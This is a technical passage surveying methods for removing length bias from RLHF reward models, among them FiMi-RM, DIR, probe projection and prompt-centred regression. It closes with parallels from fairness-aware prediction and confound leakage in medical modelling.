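The loss in ODIN penalizes only linear correlation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, penalize correlation with a curve. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. They train a standard reward model, which picks up the usual length bias.
2. They train a small network that receives only the length of a response and predicts its reward. The training maximizes the correlation between prediction and reward, so the network learns whatever curve fits best.
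3. They continue training the reward model with the preference loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its reward and that curve. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward changes.

If the small network always found the best possible curve, a correlation of zero would mean that the average reward is the same at every length. FiMi-RM therefore has nearly the same target as local regression and makes a similar assumption about quality, but it changes the reward model instead of subtracting the curve from its output. Zhao and colleagues say it is still an open question whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often value detail.

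The fitted curve supports the case against fitting a straight line. Rewards rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues compared accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the preferred answer was longer in 58% of test pairs. The length penalty in their comparison subtracts a fixed amount per token.

| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
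|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

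FiMi-RM comes closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair, with little or no loss in overall accuracy. On Qwen, it ranks the longer answer first in about 57% of pairs, down from about 65% and close to the raters' 58%. As with the similar split by Bu and colleagues, the lower accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer is not by itself evidence of over-adjustment.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) aims for independence by penalizing mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike correlation, mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. The exact length of a response proved hard to predict from the model's internal state, so the method, DIR, uses a simpler label for whether the preferred response in a pair is the longer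 one.

A small classifier predicts the pair's relative-length label from the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses. The penalty compares the log-probability that the classifier gives to the pair's own label with the average it gives to the labels of all pairs in the batch. These are equal on average if the internal states contain no information about relative length. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the difference between them and the classifier to predict the label accurately.

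The condition applies to the internal states. Scores calculated from these states cannot contain more information about the label than the states do, so the condition is stricter than one on the scores alone. It assumes that a reward model can judge quality without knowing which answer is longer, which is doubtful when the longer answer is better because it contains more. The label also ignores the size of the length difference.

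DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length only slightly. Li and colleagues trained on 80,000 comparisons and tested on RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, where the correlation was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, which was still the lowest of the methods they compared. They regard the standard model's correlation as a spurious preference for length, because the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. But the correlation is pooled across prompts, so differences between prompts may account for part of it, and a penalty on pairs would not remove that part.

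Increasing the weight of the penalty tenfold raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.4% to 70.2%. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on hard comparisons but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy ones, where simple cues are often enough. The same increase significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, which Li and colleagues call over-correction.

DIR did better on formatting. About 2% of the training pairs were added comparisons whose labels favored bold text or lists regardless of quality. A standard reward model trained on the mixture still preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both figures to about 52%. This bias was artificial and unrelated to quality by design, so the assumption behind the penalty was true.

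### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model from the inside. Just before the last layer, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the activation h. They collect the activations for padded correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems, subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, called a probe, that separates padded from concise answers. They then remove the component of every activation along it:

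$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With α = 1, the remaining activation has no component along p. The last layer then calculates the reward from h_null as usual.

If the last layer is linear with weights w, the correction is again a subtraction. The corrected reward equals the original minus (pᵀh)(wᵀp). The first factor measures how much padding the model detects in the answer, and the second measures how much moving in that direction raises the reward. Because this method doesn't regress reward on length, it doesn't guarantee zero correlation between them on any dataset. It also assumes that the direction contains padding and little else of value. Comparing padded and unpadded answers to the same problems helps because both are correct, but the padded answers also contain more explanation.

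In the padding test from the first section, projection narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and padded correct answers in all five models.

| Reward model | Padded answer ranked first, before | Padded answer ranked first, after | Concise answer ranked first, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 83.7% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
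| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |

The same probe corrected DeBERTa's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The pooled correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The rise is consistent with removing a penalty on padding, but a developer who looked only at this correlation would conclude that the method had made the second model worse. With a new probe built from the longest and shortest responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

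#### Which biases yield to projection

Fein and colleagues sort biases by whether projecting out a direction fixes them. Length bias and the penalty for admitting uncertainty both respond to this. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average before projection, and by less than 2 points for every model afterward.

They also count position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in a list, but the evidence there is more mixed. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. Skywork-Qwen-8B's fell only from 7.8 to 6.4, and Skywork-Llama-8B's did not fall.

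Projection did not work well for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an answer that the user suggests. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it reduced how often a wrong suggestion overturned a correct judgment by Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed a wrong judgment, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction for agreement contains useful information, and removing it makes the model less responsive to any suggestion.

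Fein and colleagues also place sensitivity to writing style among the biases that resist correction, though the evidence is weaker than for sycophancy. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. A linear classifier could only partly separate the styles, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which suggests that no single direction fully captures style. But removing one direction lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62, compared with 0.51 to 0.77 for length, so by this test style was no harder to remove than length.

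The strength of the projection also matters. Another experiment measured whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence when an answer was correct and low confidence when it was wrong. Full projection raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B kept its original correlation. This model was already better calibrated before projection, so removing the direction removed more real information.

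### The change of scale

Subtracting the feature's contribution usually changes the spread of the rewards. Linear residualization multiplies their standard deviation on the reference data by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between reward and feature. In the example with five responses, ρ is 0.8, so the corrected rewards have 0.6 times the original standard deviation.

Shrinking all rewards to 0.6 times their size has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.67. Training a policy on the corrected reward with the old β therefore changes the ranking of responses and also weakens optimization. Weaker optimization alone would keep the policy closer to the base policy, which might keep its answers shorter. To separate the two effects, a developer can rescale the corrected reward to match the original reward's spread or compare policies over a range of β.

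The shrinkage is large only if the feature explains much of the reward. Singhal and colleagues measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, which would give a shrinkage factor of 0.69. A correlation of 0.1 would give a factor of 0.995.

Projection can have a much larger effect. For one of the Skywork models, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 points, although accuracy hardly changed. If all reward differences shrank in proportion, this would be like multiplying β by almost four. Removing the length direction from the same model reduced the gap only slightly, to 19.8 points.

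Methods that retrain the reward model also change its scale, and scales already differ greatly between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, reports typical gaps between preferred and rejected responses of 4 to 10 points for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A value of β that suits one would be far too large or too small for the other.

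Multiplying all rewards by the same number changes nothing in best-of-N, which uses only their ranking, or in GRPO, which standardizes them within each group.

### The methods compared

The methods that add a penalty during training only push the quantity in the second column toward zero. The data listed for them come from the original experiments.

| Method | Quantity set to zero | Data used | Retraining needed |
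|---|---|---|---|
| Linear residualization | Linear correlation between reward and feature | Any scored responses | No |
| ArmoRM's verbosity penalty | Rank correlation between each rating and predicted verbosity | UltraFeedback | Only the gating network |
| Local regression | Average corrected reward at each length | Any scored responses with enough examples at each length | No |
| Product of experts | None | Anthropic dialogue comparisons | Yes |
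| ODIN | Linear correlation between quality score and length | OpenAssistant comparisons | Yes |
| FiMi-RM | Correlation between reward and a fitted curve of length | Anthropic dialogue comparisons | Yes |
| DIR | Information in the internal states about which response is longer | Skywork comparisons | Yes |
| Probe projection | Component of the activation along one direction | Padded and concise answers to GSM8K problems, or long and short answers to AlpacaEval prompts | No |

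## Choosing the data on which the correction is fitted

The same reward model and fitting method can produce very different corrections on different reference data, because how strongly quality correlates with length depends on which responses are in the data.

### Why the slope depends on the data

Suppose the reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus for length:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + 0.4 \times \text{length}.$$

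Both variables are standardized, so one unit is one standard deviation, and the units stay the same for every dataset. Regressing the reward on length alone gives the slope

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{reward}, \text{length})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})} = 0.4 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{length})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})}.$$

The last term is the slope of quality on length in the reference data. The bias is always 0.4, but the regression gives this value only if this slope is zero.

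| Reference data | Slope of quality on length | Fitted slope | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are much better | 0.5 | 0.9 | quality − 0.5 × length |
| Longer answers are slightly better | 0.1 | 0.5 | quality − 0.1 × length |
| Longer answers are worse | −0.2 | 0.2 | quality + 0.2 × length |

The first fit turns a bonus for length into a penalty. On the first dataset, quality rises by 0.5 per unit of length and the penalty cancels this rise exactly, so the corrected reward does not change with length. On the second dataset, the same corrected reward falls by 0.4 per unit of length, and on the third by 0.7. The third fit leaves half of the original bonus in place. A developer who checked any of the three corrections on the data used to fit it would find zero correlation between the corrected reward and length.

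Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding quality to the regression would bring the slope back to 0.4 on all three datasets. Lamparth and colleagues show more generally that the slope does not depend on the data if the reward is a linear function of some set of features, the regression includes all of them, and the data vary enough to tell them apart. The regression then recovers the reward model's own coefficients.

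Real reward models do not meet these conditions. Developers have no direct measure of quality to include, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that these models are non-linear in any manageable set of features.

Non-linearity alone can change the fitted slope, even when only a squared term is omitted. Lamparth and colleagues constructed a reward from a feature, its square and two other features. They then lowered the first feature's average in the reference data by 1.5 standard deviations and kept everything else the same. The fitted slope went from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction changed from a penalty on the feature to a bonus for it. A straight line can approximate a curve only near the data it is fitted to, and this curve rises around the original average and falls around the shifted one.

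### Pooled and within-prompt slopes

The prompts in the reference data also affect the slope. Suppose the data contain three answers to a factual question and three to a programming task.

| Prompt | Words | Reward | After pooled correction | After prompt-centred correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Factual question | 200 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Factual question | 300 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
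| Programming task | 300 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Programming task | 400 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Programming task | 500 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Across all six answers, reward and length have a correlation of 0.62, and the fitted line rises by 1 point per 100 words. Within each prompt, the correlation is −0.65, and the line falls by 0.5 points per 100 words. The pooled correlation is positive only because the programming task has both longer answers and higher scores.

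Subtracting the pooled slope brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero but makes the bias worse. Within each prompt, the reward now falls by 1.5 points per 100 words, three times as fast as before, and the shortest answer wins instead of the middle one.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

$$b_{\text{pooled}} = w\, b_{\text{within}} + (1 - w)\, b_{\text{between}}.$$

Here w is the share of the variance in length that lies within prompts, and b_between is the slope from regressing each prompt's average reward on its average length. In the example, w is 0.4 and b_between is 2 points per 100 words, so the pooled slope is 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 2 = 1 point per 100 words.

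Only the within-prompt slope matters for optimization, because neither best-of-N nor reinforcement learning can replace a factual question with a programming task that receives higher rewards.

Prompt-centred regression, which subtracts each prompt's averages before fitting the line, estimates this slope directly. Write r_ij and z_ij for the reward and length of answer j to prompt i, and r̄_i and z̄_i for that prompt's averages. The slope is

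$$b_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (z_{ij} - \bar z_i)(r_{ij} - \bar r_i)}{\sum_{i,j} (z_{ij} - \bar z_i)^2}.$$

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither this slope nor the optimal policy. The method needs at least two answers of different lengths for each prompt, and it can't estimate the effect of a feature that never varies within a prompt. It still fits a single slope to all prompts, with more weight on those whose answers vary most in length. If the bias is positive on some prompts and negative on others, the single slope may fit neither group.

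Pooled and within-prompt figures can also give different impressions of real data. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for training language models, reports reward scores for five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation between reward and length was 0.31. But the longest answer had the highest score for only 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance, and the chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones.

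Differences between prompts matter when developers use a reward model to filter a dataset, because answers to different prompts are then ranked against each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores, first using the original scores and then after subtracting each prompt's average score. They estimated these averages from separately generated answers.

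The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for the six main reward models. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the prompt averages contained that information. The loss also varied somewhat with the language model that wrote the reference answers.

A developer who needs the reward for both purposes can avoid this loss, because centring is necessary only for estimating the slope. The developer can then subtract that slope times length from the uncentred reward, which keeps the other differences between prompts.

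### A test with best-of-64

Fein and colleagues' experiment with local regression and probe projection also shows how a pooled correction can affect selection within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues later analyzed the experiment in more detail. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the five reward models picked the answer it scored highest.

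The local regression, or calibration, is the method from Huang, Qiu and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), with its curve fitted to the pooled data. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built the probe from the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt. They fitted both corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and 512 GSM8K problems, and tested them on 512 other prompts and 807 other problems.

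On AlpacaEval, calibration almost removed the pooled correlation between reward and length but slightly strengthened the average within-prompt correlation. The probe reduced this within-prompt correlation. The length-controlled win rates below compare answers chosen with the corrected reward against those chosen with the original, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model (AlpacaEval) | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
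|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration lowered the within-prompt correlation of every model, and for three of them it turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. This happens when the pooled slope is steeper than the within-prompt slope. Calibration brought the correlation close to zero only for the older DeBERTa model, which had the strongest within-prompt bias.

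On GSM8K, calibration pushed the four newer models the other way.

| Reward model (GSM8K) | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After probe | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, calibration | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
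| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Most models lost little accuracy from this new preference for longer answers, but AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 percentage points. The probe's gain in average accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%, came almost entirely from DeBERTa.

The probe's one clear failure was AllenAI-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval. It brought the within-prompt correlation close to zero, but the win rate fell to 46.2%, lower than with calibration. A correlation near zero on the right comparisons was therefore not enough to improve selection. The direction may have contained information about quality as well as length.

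#### What the comparison can establish

The results are good evidence that a pooled correlation can be a misleading target. They are weaker evidence that probes are better than regression, because the two methods also used the data differently. Each prompt contributed equally to the probe's long and short groups, so differences between prompts canceled in the probe but not in the calibration curve. A local regression on prompt-centred data might have removed much of the difference in performance, but the experiment did not include one.

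Calibration also used the same fixed strength for all five models. Huang and colleagues let users adjust the strength and found that about 1.4 times the standard value worked best on RewardBench. A stronger correction would probably have worsened the overshoot on AlpacaEval, and a weaker one might have reduced it.

The changes in win rate were small, between 1.8 points below and 1.2 points above parity for calibration. Lamparth and colleagues caution that length-controlled win rates can shift when the length of the selected answers changes. All the answers came from a single 1-billion-parameter model, and selecting among them is a simpler form of optimization than training a policy. The experiment also did not measure whether selection shifted toward answers with other undesirable features, such as overconfidence.

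### Preference pairs or samples from the base policy

The comparisons used to train the reward model are the most convenient reference data. They are already available, and the reward model's scores should be most reliable on responses like these. If the responses come from many language models, they also cover a wide range of lengths, but differences between those models then become a confounder again. Two answers per prompt are also too few to estimate well how the bias varies from prompt to prompt.

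A more serious problem is that the length bias may be hard to detect on these data. Lamparth and colleagues cite DPO experiments by Park and colleagues in which the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data from the training distribution, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. A correction fitted on the preference data would have removed very little.

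Samples from the base policy are closer to what the policy generates at the start of training, and the KL penalty keeps later responses fairly close to them if β is large. Since one model generates all the answers, differences in strength between models can't distort the slope. A developer can draw as many answers per prompt as the regression needs and score them with the reward model, without any human labels, though this takes computation. The fitted slope is also specific to one base policy, so a developer who uses the same reward model to train a different model should estimate the slope again.

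For policy training, base-policy samples with prompt-centred regression are therefore a better default than pooled preference pairs. The main weakness of base-policy samples is that they may contain few of the responses the policy will write later.

### Human or AI raters

A plain regression of reward on length uses no ratings, so the choice of raters affects it only through the reward model and the selection of responses. Raters matter more if the correction is part of reward model training, or if the developer adds a quality rating to the regression to avoid over-adjustment.

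Such a rating may have its own length bias. Suppose an AI judge's rating equals quality + 0.3 × length, and the reward is again quality + 0.4 × length. The reward then equals the rating plus 0.1 × length, so a regression on the rating and length gives length a coefficient of 0.1. The correction removes only the part of the bias that the judge does not share and leaves the other three quarters in the reward. Ratings from the same judge that labeled the reward model's training data are therefore a poor choice for this purpose.

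Human ratings are closer to what developers usually want to measure, but people also tend to favor longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis by Findeis and colleagues of two collections of human comparisons. Choosing the longer answer matched 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Choosing the answer that favors neutrality over information matched 40.8% of the labels to which that rule applied in Chatbot Arena and 58.0% in PRISM. Two human datasets can therefore have nearly the same length bias but differ in other preferences, which matters if the features behind those preferences are correlated with length.

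Experts may disagree even when they rate the same answers. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists used a shared rubric, and single-rater reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging more ratings from one psychiatrist would not have removed them.

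AI judges make it affordable to rate dozens of answers per prompt, and prompt-centred regression can use these extra ratings. But AI judges have a different length bias from people. Lamparth and colleagues warn that corrections fitted on human and AI preference data are not interchangeable, even if each removes the correlation on its own data. A practical compromise is to have an AI judge rate all the answers and to check a sample against several human raters, focusing on pairs that differ greatly in length.

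### The range of lengths

A fitted line also applies to lengths that never occur in the reference data. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 point per 50 words up to 200 words and no further bonus beyond that, and the reference answers are between 50 and 200 words long. If quality does not vary with length, the fit is perfect on these data. A 400-word answer gets a bonus of 4 points, but the line subtracts 8, so the answer scores 4 points below an equally good 200-word answer.

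This shape is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues found that rewards level off after about 100 tokens. Policies also leave the original range. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, PPO more than doubled the average length of answers to WebGPT questions. A correction that penalizes length too heavily can instead push the policy toward answers shorter than most of the reference data.

Local regression follows a curve within the range of the data, but the data don't determine the curve outside that range. Beyond the longest reference answer, the developer can extend the last fitted line or keep the last estimated bonus constant. Keeping it constant would be right in the example, but extending the line would be right if the bonus kept rising after 200 words. The developer can't tell which is the case from answers of up to 200 words.

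Huang and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions that the reference data are dense over the whole range of lengths and that the bias changes slowly with length. Estimates can be poor near the ends of the range even when the data include a few very long answers. In the best-of-64 experiment, each local fit used a third of the data, so the estimate for the longest answers came from the longest third, which may cover a wide range of lengths.

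Their experiments never required extrapolation, because they always corrected the same responses they had used for the fit: 5,970 from RewardBench, about 150,000 from AlpacaEval and about 300,000 samples from the models they trained. They trained those models with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, so no new response needed a score. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses, so good results with DPO are only limited evidence that a correction will hold there.

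The simplest way to widen the range of lengths is to ask the base policy for shorter and longer answers. But these instructions can also change quality. A request for a long answer to a simple question may produce padding, which lowers the slope of quality on length and therefore the fitted slope. Another option is to add responses from best-of-N selection or from a short training run with the uncorrected reward. These are closer to what optimization produces, but training with the corrected reward may produce different responses, which is one reason to refit the correction during training.

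Since no single dataset is clearly right, Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to fit the correction on at least two that differ substantially, for example one with human labels and one with AI labels. If the slopes differ, at least one of them includes something other than a constant length bias, and applying either to a new policy is risky. If the slopes match, that is weaker evidence that the correction is right, because two datasets in which longer answers are better to the same degree will give the same wrong slope.

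## Checking what the correction leaves behind: evidence from fairness and medical prediction

A corrected reward that has zero linear correlation with length may still depend on length in other ways. Researchers in fair prediction and medical diagnosis met this problem earlier. They used regression to remove the influence of variables such as a defendant's race or a patient's depression, and some then measured the dependence that remained.

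### Removing a protected attribute

Leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best prediction without a protected attribute is an average of the predictions for each value of the attribute, weighted by how likely that value is given the other inputs. Inputs that correlate with the attribute therefore partly take its place.

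Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, adjust the inputs instead. They model how each input is distributed within each racial group, then replace each value with the value at the same rank in the whole population. For example, a defendant with more prior offenses than 70% of their racial group is assigned a number of prior offenses higher than that of 70% of all defendants. Inputs that are each independent of race can still predict race in combination, so the model for each input also accounts for the inputs already adjusted. If all these models are correct, no predictor can recover race from the adjusted inputs.

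Lum and Johndrow tested the adjustment on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicted re-arrest within two years. With unadjusted inputs, the distribution of predicted risk differed widely between the two racial groups, even though race was not an input. With adjusted inputs, the two distributions were nearly identical, and the AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.71 before. They also checked the models behind the adjustment with a test that compares whole distributions, and one of the six inputs failed it.

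Komiyama and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2018. Their method, as described in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021), regresses every input on the protected attributes and keeps the residuals. It then predicts the outcome from the residuals and the attributes, capping the share of explained variance that may come from the attributes. If the cap is zero, the predictions use only the residuals. The 2021 paper calls these predictions independent of the attributes, but least squares guarantees only zero correlation. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) objects that this kind of cleaning sacrifices too much predictive accuracy. The method is still used, for instance in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026).

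Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed an alternative that leaves the inputs unchanged. They include the attribute when fitting the model, so the other inputs do not absorb its effect. When making predictions, they set the attribute to its average value for everyone.

### One example, four predictions

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, illustrate the difference with 100 invented defendants, half of them black and half white. In this example, 80% of the black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record, and the task is to predict who will fail to appear in court. A regression on both variables gives

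$$\text{risk} = 0.038 + 0.541 \times \text{record} + 0.330 \times \text{black}.$$

When the model omits race, the coefficient on the record rises to 0.707 because it now includes part of the effect of race. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the coefficient of 0.541 and sets "black" to 0.5 for everyone. The last row of the table shows the result of applying Komiyama and colleagues' cleaning, with a cap of zero, to the same numbers.

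| Method | White, no record | White, record | Black, no record | Black, record | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Race left out | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Race averaged over | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Record cleaned of race | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0 |

Averaging over race gives people with the same record the same score. A gap of 0.27 remains because the groups differ in how many people have a record. Cleaning closes the gap, but a white defendant with a record now scores 0.88 and a black defendant with one scores 0.61.

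For a reward, length corresponds to race and the number of facts to the record. In a linear model, averaging then subtracts the direct effect of length, while cleaning subtracts the total effect. A reward corrected by Pope and Sydnor's method will still legitimately correlate with length if longer answers contain more facts.

The averaging step has its own reference distribution. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that someone has to choose which distribution of the attribute to average over, usually its distribution in the data. In the example, a different choice would shift every score by the same amount. But a different choice could change the ranking if the attribute's effect depended on the other inputs, as when a reward model favors length only on some prompts.

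Lindholm and colleagues show that requiring independence also makes a model depend on the population in its data. In their example, claims depend on a permitted variable whose correlation with the protected attribute is 0.1 among one insurer's customers and zero among another's. An independence rule would bar the first insurer from using that variable but let the second use it, although it measures the same risk for both.

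Another problem with the last row of the table is that all four scores are different, so a defendant's score reveals their race exactly, even though its correlation with race is zero. Lum and Johndrow's method would avoid this by randomly reassigning records until 55% of each group had one. For individual predictions, however, they average over many such random versions, which in this example would produce four different scores again.

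### What erasure methods guarantee

Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, provided an early warning. Researchers often defined a word's gender bias as its component along a gender direction, such as the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". One debiasing method, Hard-Debiased, sets this component to zero for words that should be neutral. Another, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can drop.

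In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether gender was still recoverable. They split the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without gender labels and checked how well the clusters matched the words' original bias. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Embedding | Clusters match gender, before | Clusters match gender, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
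|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

This is because most pairs of words stay about as similar as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male words, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Both methods target one direction, and other directions may also encode gender, so the experiment does not show that recovering gender requires a nonlinear classifier.

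Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups it with RLACE, which trains a linear predictor and a projection against each other.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that remove the covariance, this one changes the representation least. The paper proves that the following conditions are equivalent for an attribute with a fixed set of categories:

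- The representation has the same average in every category.
- Every component of the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.
- No linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, whatever convex loss measures the errors.

With a convex loss, a linear predictor can do no better than if each example were replaced by the average of its category. If those averages are all the same, the predictor can do no better than making the same prediction for every example.

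LEACE does not work on a finished reward, because a linear edit of a single number can remove its covariance with length only by making the number constant. Residualization avoids this by using each response's length as well as its reward.

| Method | What it removes | Predictors it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | Component along a chosen direction | Those that use only that direction |
| INLP | Directions found by successive linear classifiers | Linear classifiers, as far as the last test shows |
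| LEACE | All covariance with the attribute | All linear predictors, for convex losses |
| Lum and Johndrow's adjustment | All dependence, if its models are right | All predictors |
| Linear residualization of a reward | Linear correlation with the feature | A straight line, for squared error |

These guarantees hold for the distribution used to fit the method. If category averages change on new data, a linear predictor may work again.

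Even the guarantee for linear predictors does not cover rankings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that members of one group can outscore members of another more often than the reverse, even when the groups have equal averages. Suppose every short answer has a corrected reward of 0, while three quarters of long answers score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a long answer beats a short one 75% of the time. This may partly explain why ODIN favored longer answers despite a correlation near zero.

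### Confound leakage in medical prediction

Medical researchers often regress each input on a confounder, such as age, and train a model on the residuals. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love et al., 2022) found that this can put information about the confounder into the inputs. This happens with the criminal record, which has two values before cleaning, both found in each group, and four afterward, each found in only one group. A linear model cannot use this information, but a decision tree can, because it splits the range of values into intervals.

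Hamdan and colleagues first studied an extreme case, in which the confounder was the outcome they wanted to predict. Regressing it out of the inputs, which should make prediction harder, improved decision trees on eight of ten public datasets, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. On bank customer data, the AUC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the cleaned inputs had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

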